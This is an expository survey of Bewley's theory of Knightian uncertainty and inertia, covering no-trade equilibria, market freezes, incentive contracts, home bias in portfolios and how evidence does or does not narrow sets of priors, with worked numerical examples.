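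When no trade is an equilibrium, it is the only equilibrium consistent with inertia. In any other, everyone who traded would be better off under every prior and nobody else would be worse off, so the endowments would be inefficient. That is impossible, because the endowments are themselves an equilibrium and every equilibrium in this model is efficient.

Calling a market without trade efficient makes it sound better than it is. Efficiency here means only that no change would raise every trader's expected utility under all of that trader's priors, and this standard is easier to meet when the sets of priors are wider. An adviser with good reason to think that half of all summers are wet could tell the two farmers who refuse to trade that they are missing valuable insurance.

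Rigotti and Shannon's model also assumes that a claim exists for every state and that all trade takes place at once. *The Existence and Efficiency of General Equilibrium with Incomplete Markets*, by Ma, shows that when there are fewer assets than states and only one good, equilibria are efficient among the allocations those assets can produce. *Dynamic Inconsistency and Inefficiency of Equilibrium under Knightian Uncertainty*, by Beissner and Zierhut (2019), lets the market reopen as news arrives. It shows that equilibria can then be inefficient unless all traders apply Bayes' rule to every prior in their sets.

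### Insurance against risk but not against uncertainty

Inertia requires every trader to prefer the outcome to their endowment. Dana and Riedel (2012), in *Intertemporal Equilibria with Knightian Uncertainty*, give a short proof that some equilibrium meets this requirement. For the proof only, they suppose that each agent maximizes its worst-case gain over its endowment. These preferences are complete, so standard theorems show that an equilibrium exists. It satisfies inertia because such agents trade only for something they prefer to their endowment. Dana and Riedel also note that measuring gains as ratios instead of differences works too, and generally leads to a different equilibrium.

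They then study an economy with two kinds of chance. Some contingencies, such as car accidents, have fairly stable probabilities, while others, such as the bankruptcy of a particular firm with a middling credit rating, are hard to estimate. In the model, two people's incomes always add up to the same amount, and each income is the sum of two random walks, which take a random step up or down every period. Everyone knows the average step of the first walk is zero, but the average for the second could be anything from −κ to κ, so κ measures the amount of ambiguity.

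The two people always insure fully against the first walk because they agree on its distribution, so both are better off replacing it with its average. Whether they also insure against the second depends on κ. With the model's utility function and step sizes, the variation in each walk is as bad as losing half a unit of income per period, so keeping both walks is as bad as losing one unit. Under a person's most optimistic prior, however, the second walk adds κ to their income each period. If κ is greater than 1, keeping both walks looks better under that prior than insuring fully, so inertia rules out full insurance.

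For κ of at least 1, there is instead an equilibrium in which both people insure against the first walk but keep all their exposure to the second, so only the market for the second walk freezes. It freezes because each side has some prior under which its own uncertain income is too good to give up, not because of pessimism. Maxmin agents in the same economy would insure fully against both walks, however large κ was. Maxmin farmers trading one for one would also swap 50 in every row of the table.

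### How much the theory predicts

Inertia leaves infinitely many equilibria, although Dana and Riedel had hoped it might reduce their number. When κ is below 1, other equilibria lie arbitrarily close to full insurance, and when κ is 1 or more, others lie close to the freeze. The interest rate is not unique either. Without inertia, it could lie anywhere from ρ, the rate at which people discount the future, to ρ + κ²/2. Inertia narrows this range but still allows more than one rate.

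The theory therefore gives an economist little help in forecasting a price. For Ann and Ben, with priors from 0.3 to 0.6 and from 0.5 to 0.8, every price from 50 to 60 is an equilibrium at which neither wants to buy or sell. The economist also cannot tell from prices and holdings at one moment that preferences are incomplete. Carlier and Dana show that, under suitable conditions, every equilibrium with incomplete preferences is also an equilibrium for agents with complete preferences, given a suitable choice of utility function from each agent's set. For Bewley's agents, this means choosing a suitable prior. *Pareto Optimality and Indeterminancy of General Equilibrium under Knightian Uncertainty* (2018) establishes a similar equivalence for incomplete markets.

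The objection has less force if the aim is to predict how much people trade. If the price of the ticket moves from 52 to 58 while Ann and Ben's priors stay the same, neither trades. A trader with linear utility and a single prior of 0.55 would buy at 52 and sell at 58. Wider sets of priors should also mean less trade, and economists can test this with an independent measure of how unsure people are. Rigotti and Shannon show that, despite the indeterminacy, equilibrium prices and allocations vary continuously with the underlying conditions, so adding a little uncertainty to a standard economy changes them only a little.

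### Quotes without trades

An onlooker in Ann and Ben's market would see a bid of 50, an ask of 60 and no trades. *Liquidity and valuation in an uncertain world* (Easley and O'Hara, 2010) describes a similar pattern between 2007 and 2009, when many financial assets traded little or not at all, even though many of them had bid and ask prices. The paper uses Bewley's theory to explain how traders facing extreme uncertainty could post quotes at which nobody trades.

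They also argue that such quotes are a poor guide to an asset's "fair value". In the example, the bid is the ticket's value under Ben's most pessimistic prior, and the ask is its value under Ann's most optimistic one. If Ann had to report the value of her ticket in her accounts, neither number would be a price at which anyone had traded one or a best estimate of its value.

A market can also freeze because sellers know more than buyers, a problem called adverse selection. Suppose half of all mortgage bonds are worth 100 and half are worth 20, and only the owners know which are which. Owners need cash and will accept 90% of a bond's value. The average bond is worth 60, but at that price only owners of bad bonds sell. Buyers anticipate this and offer no more than 20, so the good bonds go unsold. Kurlat (2015), in *Liquidity as Social Expertise*, adds that such a breakdown can perpetuate itself,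 because people learn to interpret public information from a market's track record, and without trade the market adds nothing to that record.

The two explanations are hard to tell apart in the crisis. In Kurlat's model, liquidity falls when unexpected events make people doubt their valuation models, especially in newer markets. Such doubts are also a good reason to widen a set of priors. Krishnamurthy (2009), in *Amplification Mechanisms in Liquidity Crises*, similarly traces investors' Knightian uncertainty to unusual shocks to untested financial innovations. He also describes a second mechanism, in which losses force owners to sell, which lowers prices and causes further losses. That mechanism explains falling prices better than it explains an absence of trade.

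A cleaner test would use assets whose owners plainly know no more than the buyers, such as bonds that a court-appointed trustee sells from a bankrupt firm. Buyers would have no reason to avoid these bonds because of adverse selection. If the buyers and the trustee are all unsure of the bonds' value, Bewley's theory still allows them to refuse every price.

Maxmin preferences can also explain this. In 1992 James Dow and Sérgio Werlang showed that a maxmin investor who starts without an asset will buy it only at a price below its lowest expected value and sell it short only at a price above its highest, as Bewley's agent would.

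But Ann already owns a ticket. If she and Ben used maxmin, she would value it at 30 and he at 50, so they would trade at any price in between. When owners and buyers all have linear utility, a maxmin owner keeps the ticket only if the buyers are at least as pessimistic as she is. The banks in the crisis already held the assets that stopped trading, so the freeze fits Bewley's rule more naturally than maxmin, unless potential buyers were at least as worried as the banks.

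Mandler (2013) explains why many economists thought the maxmin argument had little effect on markets as a whole. Someone whose consumption varies between states generally has only one worst-case prior, and so reacts to small price changes like an agent with a single prior. If total resources vary between states, some people's consumption must vary too, and that is usually enough to determine prices. Beissner and Zierhut note that Mandler found an exception in economies with production. Bewley's agents, by contrast, have a range of acceptable prices whatever they own. In *No-arbitrage with Incomplete Preferences*, Dana and Le Van (2012) prove that when traders are risk-averse and can sell short without limit, the condition for an equilibrium to exist is the same under maxmin and Bewley's rule.

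### Contracts and auctions

Uncertainty can change the terms of a deal even when it does not prevent one. Rigotti (2001), in *Imprecise Beliefs in a Principal Agent Model*, considers an employer who cannot observe how hard a worker tries. The worker is new to the firm and has a set of priors about how his effort affects output, while the employer has a single prior inside that set.

Suppose a project succeeds with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8 if the worker tries hard, and between 0.3 and 0.6 if he doesn't. Trying hard costs him 10, and he could earn 20 elsewhere. No bonus for success can make him prefer trying hard to slacking, because his chance of success might be 0.5 if he tries and 0.6 if he slacks.

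Inertia makes the employer's task easier. Rigotti takes the worker's outside job as the status quo, so the employer only has to make hard work better than that job under every prior, and slacking no better than it under at least one. A flat wage of 1 and a bonus of 60 for success are enough. Hard work is then worth at least 1 + 30 − 10 = 21, while slacking may be worth only 1 + 18 = 19. This solution is a little fragile because the worker still cannot rank hard work against slacking. It works only if he keeps comparing slacking with a job he has already turned down.

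In standard theory, the best contract often pays a different wage for each of many possible output levels. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2011), in *Knightian uncertainty and moral hazard*, give conditions under which the best contract with a Bewley worker is always a flat payment plus a bonus. Every extra distinction between output levels adds another probability the worker is unsure about, and the employer has to provide incentives that hold under all the worker's priors. A worker with linear utility doesn't benefit from the extra complexity. Many real contracts have this form, but that isn't specific evidence for Bewley's theory, because Dumav and Khan find that such contracts can also induce the desired effort under other attitudes to ambiguity.

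In the standard model, an employer can avoid the problem by selling the firm to a worker who is not risk averse. Rigotti shows that this fails with inertia. Suppose success brings in 200, and the employer thinks the probability of success is 0.65 if the worker tries hard. Under the contract above, she expects to keep 0.65 × 140 − 1 = 90, so she will not sell for less. But the worker will pay at most 0.5 × 200 − 10 − 20 = 70. On this account, the people who are least uncertain about a firm tend to own it.

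Uncertainty can also protect people from a seller who tries to take all their expected profit. Suppose a strong bidder expects a profit of 30 from an auction and a weak bidder expects 10, but the seller cannot tell them apart. The strong bidder gives an event H a probability of 0.6, and the weak bidder gives it 0.4. The seller can offer a choice between a flat entry fee of 30 and a fee that charges 70 if H occurs but pays the bidder 30 if it does not. Given their own probabilities, the weak bidder expects the second fee to cost 10 and the strong bidder expects it to cost 30, so neither is left with any expected profit. In the standard model, sellers can nearly always find fees like these, which would make private information worthless to the people who have it.

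The scheme fails if both bidders also regard 0.5 as a possible probability for H. Under that prior, the second fee would have to cost at most 10 for the weak bidder to accept it and at least 30 for the strong bidder not to gain by choosing it. *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* shows that sellers can take the whole profit when bidders' sets of priors are small enough, but not when they are large. If the sets overlap enough, the seller can do no better than offering every bidder the same contract.

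Bidders may also be unsure what the goods are worth to them. In a Vickrey auction of one item, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so a bidder who knows her own value can do no better than bid it. Chiesa, Micali and Zhu (2015), in *Knightian Analysis of the Vickrey Mechanism*, study the version with several identical goods and bidders who know only a range for their values. These bidders don't have a single best bid, and no mechanism that gives them one works well. But if they avoid dominated bids, the Vickrey auction still does about as well in the worst case as any mechanism could.

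## Portfolio inertia and home bias

An investor shows portfolio inertia if there is a range of prices over which they neither buy nor sell. Ann, who buys a ticket only below 30 and sells only above 60, is a simple example. But most investors choose among many assets. The standard advice is to spread money across countries, because shares that don't rise and fall together are less risky in combination. Home bias is the tendency to hold far more domestic shares than this advice recommends.

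### How much investors keep at home

In *Investor Diversification and International Equity Markets* (1991), French and Poterba estimated that Japanese investors kept more than 98% of their share portfolios in domestic shares, Americans 94% and Britons 82%. Under a simple model of investor behavior, these portfolios implied that investors in each country expected domestic shares to return several percentage points a year more than foreign ones. French and Poterba attributed the pattern to investors' own choices rather than to institutional barriers.

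A common measure of home bias is

1 − (foreign share of the portfolio ÷ foreign share of the world market),

which is 0 for someone who holds the world market and 1 for someone who holds only domestic shares. Conversable Economist's *the home bias puzzle* (2013) reports that Australians had 76.1% of their share investments in a domestic market that made up 1.8% of the world total, which gives a home bias of 0.76.

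The bias has since weakened in many countries. State Street Global Advisors' *Home Bias in Australian Equity Allocations* puts the Australian figure at 58% in 2014 and 44% in 2024. MSCI's *Five Takeaways for Country Investing from 2025's Historic Equity Shift* (2025) covers exchange-traded funds, which trade like shares. Funds listed in the United States had 80% of their money in American shares, which made up 63% of the world market, giving a home bias of about 0.46. MSCI found stronger biases in Japan, India and China.

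### An investor who stays put

Suppose Carla has all her savings in home shares, with an expected return of 6% a year under every prior. The expected return m on foreign shares could be anything from 1% to 11%. Returns in both markets have a standard deviation σ of 20% and a correlation ρ of 0.5, and Carla's aversion to risk, γ, is 2. If she moves a fraction x of her savings abroad, standard portfolio theory puts her gain, expressed as a sure return, at

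x(m − 6%) + γσ²(1 − ρ)x(1 − x) = x(m − 2% − 4%·x).

The first term on the left is the difference in expected returns, and the second is the benefit of diversification. With a single prior that gave foreign shares an expected return of 6%, Carla would move half her savings abroad and gain the equivalent of 1% a year.

With the whole range of priors, she moves no money. Her range includes priors under which m is 2% or less, and under those priors every move abroad makes her worse off. If m is 2% or more, selling foreign shares short makes her worse off. She therefore keeps her portfolio unchanged as long as her range of expected foreign returns includes 2%.

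Suppose a foreign share costs 100 today and its expected value in a year is between 101 and 111. If the volatility of returns stays the same, Carla starts buying only when the price falls below about 99, and sells short only when it rises above about 109.

This argument applies equally to foreign shares. If Carla had inherited a portfolio of only foreign shares, she would keep it as long as her range of expected foreign returns included 10%, which is true at any price from about 92 to 101. At a price of 100, she would keep any mix of home and foreign shares she already owned. Two people with the same beliefs and tastes can therefore hold opposite portfolios without either expecting higher returns from their own.

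Inertia also makes investors cautious when they move. If foreign shares become cheaper and the range shifts to between 3% and 13%, an investor who maximizes the worst-case gain over the status quo puts only 12.5% abroad, whereas one with a single prior of 8% would put 75% abroad.

### More indecision, wider inaction

Karni and Vierø use a portfolio problem to show how inertia grows with incompleteness. One security pays a dollar if an event H occurs, another pays a dollar if it does not, and q is the price of the first in units of the second. An investor who holds equal numbers of both, and whose priors for H range from p to p′, keeps them whenever q is between p/(1 − p) and p′/(1 − p′). If the priors range from 0.3 to 0.6, the investor keeps them at any q from 0.43 to 1.5. If the priors range from 0.4 to 0.5, this interval shrinks to between 0.67 and 1.

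An uneven portfolio shifts the range of q in which the investor does not trade, but does not eliminate it. With logarithmic utility, priors from 0.3 to 0.6, and twice as many securities on H as on not-H, the investor does not trade when q is between 0.21 and 0.75. Indecision about tastes also matters when holdings are uneven. If the investor also considers a square-root utility function, which is less risk averse, the upper limit rises to 1.06. With equal holdings, adding this function would make no difference, because the investor has the same wealth in both states.

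Karni and Vierø prove that if one investor is more undecided than another about both beliefs and tastes, the first will keep any given portfolio over at least as wide a range of prices. If one is more undecided about beliefs and the other about tastes, either could be more inert.

They also show that as an investor's preferences become more incomplete, the set of portfolios she might choose grows, which makes her behavior harder to predict. But their set includes portfolios that inertia would rule out. When Carla's range is from 3% to 13%, every undominated portfolio has at least 12.5% abroad, while every portfolio that improves on her home shares under every prior has less than 25% abroad.

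### Fear of leaving the familiar

Cao, Han and colleagues (2011), in *Fear of the Unknown*, build a theory of home bias on Bewley's rule and use the worst-case gain over the status quo to choose among improvements. Unlike Bewley, they interpret the rule as fear of change, so their investors think of worst cases only when they consider departing from what they have. The two accounts predict the same trades, but someone who thinks investors are merely frightened has more reason to encourage them to diversify.

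In a 2007 version of the paper, Cao and colleagues tie the set of priors to data. An investor estimates a share's average return from T past observations and takes seriously any figure within β standard errors of the estimate. The gap between the investor's selling and buying prices for a small amount of the share is then

2βσ/√T.

With a standard deviation of 50% and 100 observations, one standard error is 5%. If β = 1, the investor is about as reluctant to trade as someone who pays a 5% transaction cost.

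The model can also explain why people own so few different shares. Suppose there are 500 similar shares, each pair has a correlation of 0.5, and β is 2. An investor who starts with equal amounts of four of them sees no reason to add others. Customers of one large discount broker held 4.3 different shares on average.

Cao and colleagues then used annual returns from 1975 to 2006 to estimate how large β must be to keep an investor entirely in domestic assets.

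| Country | Gain from diversifying, without familiarity bias | β needed to stay at home |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 6.2% | above 2 |
| Japan | 10.7% | just under 3 |
| United Kingdom | 0.6% | about 0.5 |
| United States | 0.5% | about 0.5 |

The British and American figures are easy to believe, since half a standard error is very little doubt. The Japanese figure is harder to believe, because Japanese investors had the most to gain from diversifying, yet French and Poterba found that they had the strongest home bias of the three countries. The model can account for this only if Japanese investors were much less sure of their estimates than British and American investors were. But the data include Japan's long slump after 1990, which investors could not have foreseen in the 1980s.

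### Extra returns without extra risk aversion

Inertia can affect prices as well as holdings. In Cao and colleagues' model of two countries, some investors in each fear the unfamiliar and the rest do not. When the fearful investors have little doubt, they diversify less in both countries, and the effects on prices cancel. When they have a lot of doubt, they all hold only home shares, and the other investors set the same prices as before. But at intermediate levels of doubt, the fearful investors in one country may sell some of their home shares while those in the other country still refuse to buy any. The price then has to fall until the other investors will hold the surplus. Cao and colleagues call the resulting extra return an unfamiliarity premium.

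Ortoleva shows that a premium can arise even if investors are risk neutral. His model uses the version of his theory with a single prior inside the set. An investor can buy a bond, buy a newly issued stock or do nothing, which is the status quo. Suppose the bond costs 95 and pays 100. The stock pays 150 in a good state and 50 in a bad one, and market analysts consider the two states equally likely, so its expected payoff is also 100. The investor agrees with the analysts when there is no status quo, but otherwise considers every probability of the good state from 0.4 to 0.6.

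At a price of 95, the stock has an expected loss of 5 under the lowest prior, so the investor buys the bond. The investor buys the stock only if its price falls to 90. At that price, its expected return is about 11% by the analysts' estimate, compared with about 5% for the bond. The status quo affects the price even though the investor never chooses it. An economist who ignored the status quo would conclude that the investor was risk averse. Ortoleva offers this as a solution to the equity premium puzzle, which is that standard models need implausibly high risk aversion to explain the returns on shares.

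But the premium depends on who owns the stock at the start. If the investor already owned it and the only alternative were cash, they would refuse to sell for less than 110, the stock's expected payoff under the most optimistic prior. Ortoleva's result therefore fits new shares better than shares already held. He also acknowledges that maxmin and several related models produce a similar premium, so observing a premium would not show which model was right.

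### Who starts new businesses

In *Market Innovation and Entrepreneurship*, Bewley (1989) argued that innovation, which requires leaving the status quo, is the natural domain of individual investors with unusually low aversion to uncertainty. In his theory, these investors have smaller sets of priors.

Suppose a venture costs 100 and pays 250 if it succeeds. A person who puts the probability of success between 0.3 and 0.6 turns it down, because the expected payoff could be as low as 75. Another person, who puts it between 0.42 and 0.48, invests, because the expected payoff is at least 105. Both ranges have a midpoint of 0.45, so the investor's estimate is more precise but no more optimistic.

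Bewley added that the reluctance is greater when people have to cooperate. If every partner must agree to a venture, it has to look good under every prior that any of them holds. Similarly, he expected new markets for insuring hard-to-measure risks to be difficult to start, because they succeed only if many people enter.

The obvious alternative explanation is that entrepreneurs are just optimists. In a 2025 working paper, Joshua Gans finds that Bewley's model preserves key predictions of the Bayesian account of entrepreneurship, including those about experiments and venture finance, so testing these predictions may not distinguish Bewley's model from optimism. Entrepreneurs' responses to offers for their businesses might. The entrepreneur in the example would sell the venture for anything above 120, but an optimist with a single prior of 0.6 would not sell for less than 150.

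### Other reasons to stay at home

Trading costs also produce a range of prices over which investors do nothing. *International Portfolio Choice with Frictions* (Bacchetta, Tièche and van Wincoop, 2021) finds that the international portfolios of American mutual funds depend on what the funds held a month earlier, as well as on expected returns. This is good evidence of inertia, but it doesn't show what causes it. Costs are a weaker explanation for where people put new savings, because someone with cash has to pay to buy shares in either market. Bewley's theory also has trouble explaining this choice, because if the status quo is cash and both markets are equally uncertain, the investor should be as reluctant to buy home shares as foreign ones. The theory predicts home bias in new savings only if the default is a home fund or the investor is less sure about foreign returns.

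Investors may instead know more about companies near them. Cooper, Sercu and Vanpée (2017), in *A measure of pure home bias*, treat home bias as part of a general tendency to hold less in more distant countries, and find additional home bias only in emerging markets. Inertia alone does not explain why distance should matter among countries where an investor owns nothing, but wider sets of priors for remote countries would. If investors know more about local companies, they should also do better on those companies' shares, but Cao and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Seasholes and Zhu in which individual American investors did worse on local shares than on remote ones. *Experimental Evidence Of Source Preference Home Bias Explained By Familiarity Not Ambiguity* (2023) attributes the bias to familiarity itself, which a person can have with shares they have never owned.

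Home shares can also be a hedge. MSCI notes that they may suit investors who need to match future payments in their own currency. Mishra and Anwar, in *Exploring the cost of home bias in international equity investment*, estimate that home bias costs investors between 0.43% a year in France and 7.15% in Türkiye. The average cost across 37 countries is lower when they account for human capital. Hedging cannot explain why employees hold so much of their own company's stock, because that stock is likely to fall just when their jobs are at risk. Cao and colleagues cite a finding that company stock made up about a third of retirement plan assets in a sample of large American firms. Inertia would explain why workers keep shares their employer gives them, but they also put about a quarter of their discretionary contributions into company stock.

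Maxmin preferences can produce home bias if foreign shares are more ambiguous. With Carla's beliefs, a maxmin investor would hold only home shares, because foreign ones might return as little as 1%. But this investor would also sell an inherited foreign portfolio, which Carla would keep. If home returns were just as uncertain as foreign ones, the maxmin investor would split the money equally, while Carla would still not trade. *Optimal consumption and portfolio choice with ambiguity* (2014) shows that a maxmin investor holds less of an asset as its expected return becomes more uncertain, and eventually holds none. Karni and Vierø quote Dow and Werlang as saying that Bewley's theory implies a "tendency not to trade" and maxmin a "tendency not to hold a position".

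Maxmin investors can also be inert, but mainly when they hold no risk. In the model of *Optimal Investment and Equilibrium Pricing under Ambiguity* (2022), the inertia disappears if the investor already bears a separate risk that the asset cannot hedge.

*Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* (2015) reports a study by Dimmock and colleagues in which more ambiguity-averse households owned fewer foreign shares and more of their employer's stock. Such surveys do not settle whether home bias comes from ambiguity aversion or inertia. Separating the two explanations would require evidence of what people do with shares they did not choose. A takeover could provide it if a foreign company buys a domestic one and pays its shareholders in foreign shares.

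| Explanation | Investor left with only foreign shares | Investor with new cash |
|---|---|---|
| Bewley's rule with inertia | keeps them | keeps the cash unless shares are better under every prior |
| Trading costs | keeps them if switching costs more than it gains | diversifies, if the gain covers the cost |
| Better information about home | moves mostly into home shares | buys mostly home shares |
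| Hedging | moves mostly into home shares | buys mostly home shares |
| Maxmin, with foreign shares more ambiguous | moves mostly into home shares | buys mostly home shares |

If the shareholders kept their foreign shares, trading costs could still be the reason. To test this, a broker could waive its fees for a random group of them and see whether they started to diversify. Researchers could also check whether investors trade less when uncertainty is greater but costs are the same. Cao and colleagues suggest measuring uncertainty from the forecasts of professional analysts.

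## Whether evidence removes inertia

Carla keeps her home shares because she is unsure what foreign shares will return. More data could narrow her range of expected returns. If her priors all came to agree, she would become an ordinary expected utility maximizer. Whether that happens depends on the priors she starts with and on what she can learn from the data.

### Updating one prior at a time

An agent with a single prior learns by Bayes' rule. If it sees evidence that is four times as likely when H is true as when H is false, it multiplies its odds on H by four. An agent with a set of priors can apply the same rule to each prior, which economists call prior-by-prior updating.

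Suppose a forecaster who is right 80% of the time tells the agent in the running example that H will occur. The agent's probabilities for H, which ran from 0.3 to 0.6, now run from 0.63 to 0.86, so it will buy the ticket at any price below 63. If a second, independent forecaster with the same record then predicts that H will not occur, the range goes back to 0.3 to 0.6. The agent has more evidence but is just as undecided as it was at the start, because the first report multiplies the odds of H by four under every prior and the second divides them by four.

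The usual argument for this rule is that it keeps earlier and later preferences consistent. If an agent will prefer f to g whatever it learns, it should prefer f now. *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider 2002) shows that a maxmin agent meets this requirement only if it updates prior by prior and its set of priors is "rectangular", meaning that it contains every combination of one prior's beliefs about the next observation with other priors' beliefs about what follows. The unanimity rule meets the requirement with any set of priors. If f has higher expected utility than g under a given prior after every possible observation, it also has higher expected utility under that prior beforehand, because the earlier expected utility is an average of the later ones. When this is true under every prior, the agent prefers f from the start.

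### A family of priors that converge

Repeated trials usually teach an agent more than forecasts of a single event. Suppose a doctor can give each patient an old treatment, which succeeds half the time, or a new one whose success rate θ is unknown. The statistician Peter Walley proposed a set of priors for such problems, which Bernard (2006) sets out in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*. With only two outcomes, each prior is a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

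θ^(st−1) · (1−θ)^(s(1−t)−1).

Here t is the success rate the doctor expects before any trials, and the strength s measures how firmly she expects it. After k successes in n trials, she expects a success rate of

(k + st) / (n + s).

This is the rate she would calculate if she added s imaginary patients to the data, a fraction t of whom had recovered. Walley fixes s and allows every t between 0 and 1, so the expected success rate lies between k/(n+s) and (k+s)/(n+s).

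Before any trials, the range runs from 0 to 1. Its width after n trials is s/(n+s), so s is the number of trials needed to halve the initial width. A single uniform prior has no such range to narrow. It gives an expected success rate of 0.5 both before any trials and after 100 successes and 100 failures. With s = 2, Walley's range is 0 to 1 before any trials and 0.495 to 0.505 after those 200.

Now suppose the new treatment succeeds in 60% of trials and the old one is the status quo. The doctor switches when even her lowest expected success rate is above 0.5:

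0.6n / (n + s) > 0.5, which means n > 5s.

She therefore needs more than 10 trials if s is 2, and more than 100 if s is 20.

| Trials | Successes | Range if s = 2 | Range if s = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.50 to 0.67 | 0.20 to 0.87 |
| 50 | 30 | 0.58 to 0.62 | 0.43 to 0.71 |
| 100 | 60 | 0.59 to 0.61 | 0.50 to 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 0.599 to 0.601 | 0.59 to 0.61 |

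A second doctor, whose status quo is the new treatment, would keep it throughout. The two doctors treat their patients differently at first but eventually agree, so the status quo stops mattering. The range never closes, but it soon becomes too narrow to affect most decisions. For a ticket that pays 100 if the next patient recovers, the gap between the buying and selling prices after n trials is 100s/(n+s). If s is 2, the gap falls to 2 after 98 trials.

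Bernard suggests a strength of 1 or 2. With s = 2, a doctor would switch after 9 successes in 15 trials, even though a treatment no better than the old one would do at least that well about 30% of the time. The range measures disagreement among priors, with no extra margin for luck. A doctor who cares only about the expected number of recoveries has no reason to wait if switching raises that number under every prior.

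### When the truth is not among the possibilities

Convergence does not require Beta distributions. Massimo Marinacci proved in 2002 that ambiguity about an urn fades as an agent repeatedly draws a ball and replaces it, provided that every prior gives the true composition a positive probability. Marinacci and Massari (2019), in *Learning from ambiguous and misspecified models*, extend this to agents that have ruled out the truth. With finitely many models, ambiguity fades if the data clearly favor one and every prior gives each model at least some fixed positive probability.

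Such an agent can become certain of something false. Suppose the doctor considers only two success rates, one third and two thirds, and the true rate is 60%. The data will favor two thirds, and all her priors will converge on it. She will then give up a treatment that she knows works 65% of the time for one that works 60% of the time. If she had stayed undecided, inertia would have kept her on the better treatment.

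If the true rate is exactly one half, the data never permanently favor either model, and her indecision persists. Marinacci and Massari note that such ties would be rare if the truth were drawn at random from all the possibilities, but they hesitate to conclude that ambiguity usually fades in practice. Investors, for example, have a great deal of data on stock returns but no test that singles out one model.

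### Confidence intervals as sets of beliefs

Economists often report seemingly exact results from data, which is hard to reconcile with a theory in which beliefs are vague. In his 1988 paper on econometric inference, Bewley argued that some of their standard methods are Knightian in spirit. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that covers the true value in 95% of repeated samples, so under the standard interpretation it does not describe anyone's beliefs. But Bewley defined a standardized degree of uncertainty aversion and matched each degree with a set of linear regression priors centered on a uniform prior. After updating, the expected values under these priors form a set with the same properties as a confidence region.

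Suppose an economist estimates that a training program raises earnings by 2%, with a standard error of 1.5 points. The 95% interval, from −0.9% to 4.9%, includes zero, so a conventional test does not reject the hypothesis that the program has no effect. A Bewley agent whose expected values for the effect span the same interval cannot say whether the program raises or lowers earnings, and so may reasonably act as if it had no effect. Bewley concluded that classical statisticians are, to this extent, unknowingly Knightian decision makers, and asked how much uncertainty aversion the popular 5% significance level implies.

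No single value of s in Walley's priors matches a one-sided test at the 5% level. If the new treatment succeeds in 60% of trials, the test rejects a rate of one half after about 68 trials, which is when a doctor with s = 14 would switch. If it succeeds in 55%, the test rejects after about 271 trials, which corresponds to s = 27. The matching s varies because sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, whereas the width of Walley's range is roughly inversely proportional to the number itself. Someone who always tests at 5% is therefore more cautious about small improvements than any doctor with a fixed s.

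The slower rate matters a lot in financial markets. Carla's foreign shares have a standard deviation of 20% a year, so two standard errors of their average return come to 40%/√T after T years. Suppose the average so far is 6% and she takes seriously any figure within two standard errors of it. Then her range of 1% to 11% corresponds to 64 years of data. She starts buying foreign shares only when the range excludes 2%, which takes more than 100 years.

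### Priors that never learn

Suppose the doctor allows priors of every strength. After 600 successes in 1,000 trials, a prior with t = 0.1 and s = 1,000,000 still gives an expected success rate of just over 0.1. For any amount of data, some prior is strong enough that the data barely change it, so the range of expected success rates stays at 0 to 1. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Bewley's inertia assumption is about what the agent does, but belief inertia makes that inertia permanent too.

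An agent might adopt such a set to start from complete ignorance. According to *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009), Walley thought an ignorant agent should satisfy two principles. It should treat all outcomes alike, and the probability it gives to drawing a red marble should not depend on whether it lists blue and green separately or together as "other". Only a probability range from 0 to 1 satisfies both. Walley also proved that an agent with completely open beliefs about everything never learns. His family with a fixed s is a compromise, in which the agent is wholly ignorant about the next outcome but not about every feature of the process.

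This compromise fails if there is any chance, however small, that a nurse records an outcome wrongly. If the first two patients recover and s is 2, the range is 0.5 to 1 when the records are certain to be correct. Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani (2005) prove in *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance* that when errors are possible, the range stays at 0 to 1 whatever the records show. Under a prior that makes it almost certain that the treatment always fails, the best explanation of two recorded recoveries is that the nurse made two mistakes.

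Only such extreme priors cause the problem. In one of their examples, with 35 observations and a 20% error rate, the probability of one outcome was about 0.34 across almost the whole range of priors, and rose to 1 only when t was above 0.99999. Excluding the extreme priors would solve the problem, but the agent would no longer start from near-ignorance. Bewley's axioms do not require an agent to start there, so they allow it to exclude these priors.

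Another solution is to drop priors that fit the data badly. In *Learning Under Ambiguity* (Epstein and Schneider, 2007), the agent discards any theory under which the observations are less than α times as likely as under the best-fitting theory. With α = 0.1, 600 successes in 1,000 trials would be enough for the agent to discard the stubborn prior. But a Bewley agent that discards priors may lose the consistency that justified updating. It could prefer f to g after every possible observation, yet be unable to rank them beforehand because it has not discarded the priors under which g is better.

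### Evidence that widens the range

More information can also make an agent less decided, an effect statisticians call dilation. Suppose someone has tossed a fair coin, and the agent can have 45 in cash or a bet that pays 100 on heads. The bet is worth 50 under every prior, so the agent would give up the cash for it. Before the agent chooses, a friend who has seen the coin and knows whether H is true offers to tell the agent whether the two "match", meaning that the coin landed heads and H is true, or tails and H is false.

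If the friend reports a match, the coin landed heads exactly when H is true, so the probability of heads is the probability of H, which runs from 0.3 to 0.6. If the friend reports no match, the probability of heads runs from 0.4 to 0.7. Either report turns an exact probability of 0.5 into a range that includes 0.45, so an agent whose status quo is the cash keeps it.

The agent can foresee this. Under every prior, it expects 50 if the friend stays silent and 45 if the friend speaks, so it would pay almost 5 not to hear the report. Prior-by-prior updating guarantees that an agent that will prefer the bet after every report also prefers it now, but it doesn't guarantee the reverse. As with the two bets on H, the agent avoids the loss if it decides on the bet in advance and treats that plan as its status quo.

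### Questions that data leave open

Some ranges stay wide because the data do not bear on the source of the disagreement. Suppose a fifth of the patients in a trial of a new treatment drop out, and 60% of the rest recover. The overall success rate is 48% if none of the dropouts recovered and 68% if all of them did. A larger trial with the same dropout and recovery rates would give the same range. If the old treatment has a success rate of 50%, a doctor who admits both possibilities keeps it. Assuming that dropouts do as well as everyone else would put the new treatment's success rate at 60% and favor switching, but the trial contains no evidence for that assumption.

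Economists call this partial identification. *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (Manski 2025) reports that it is typical when researchers ask what they can credibly learn about a policy's effects on the population of interest. A Bewley agent that admits every possibility the data allow will therefore keep many existing policies indefinitely. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the stronger assumptions are reasonable.

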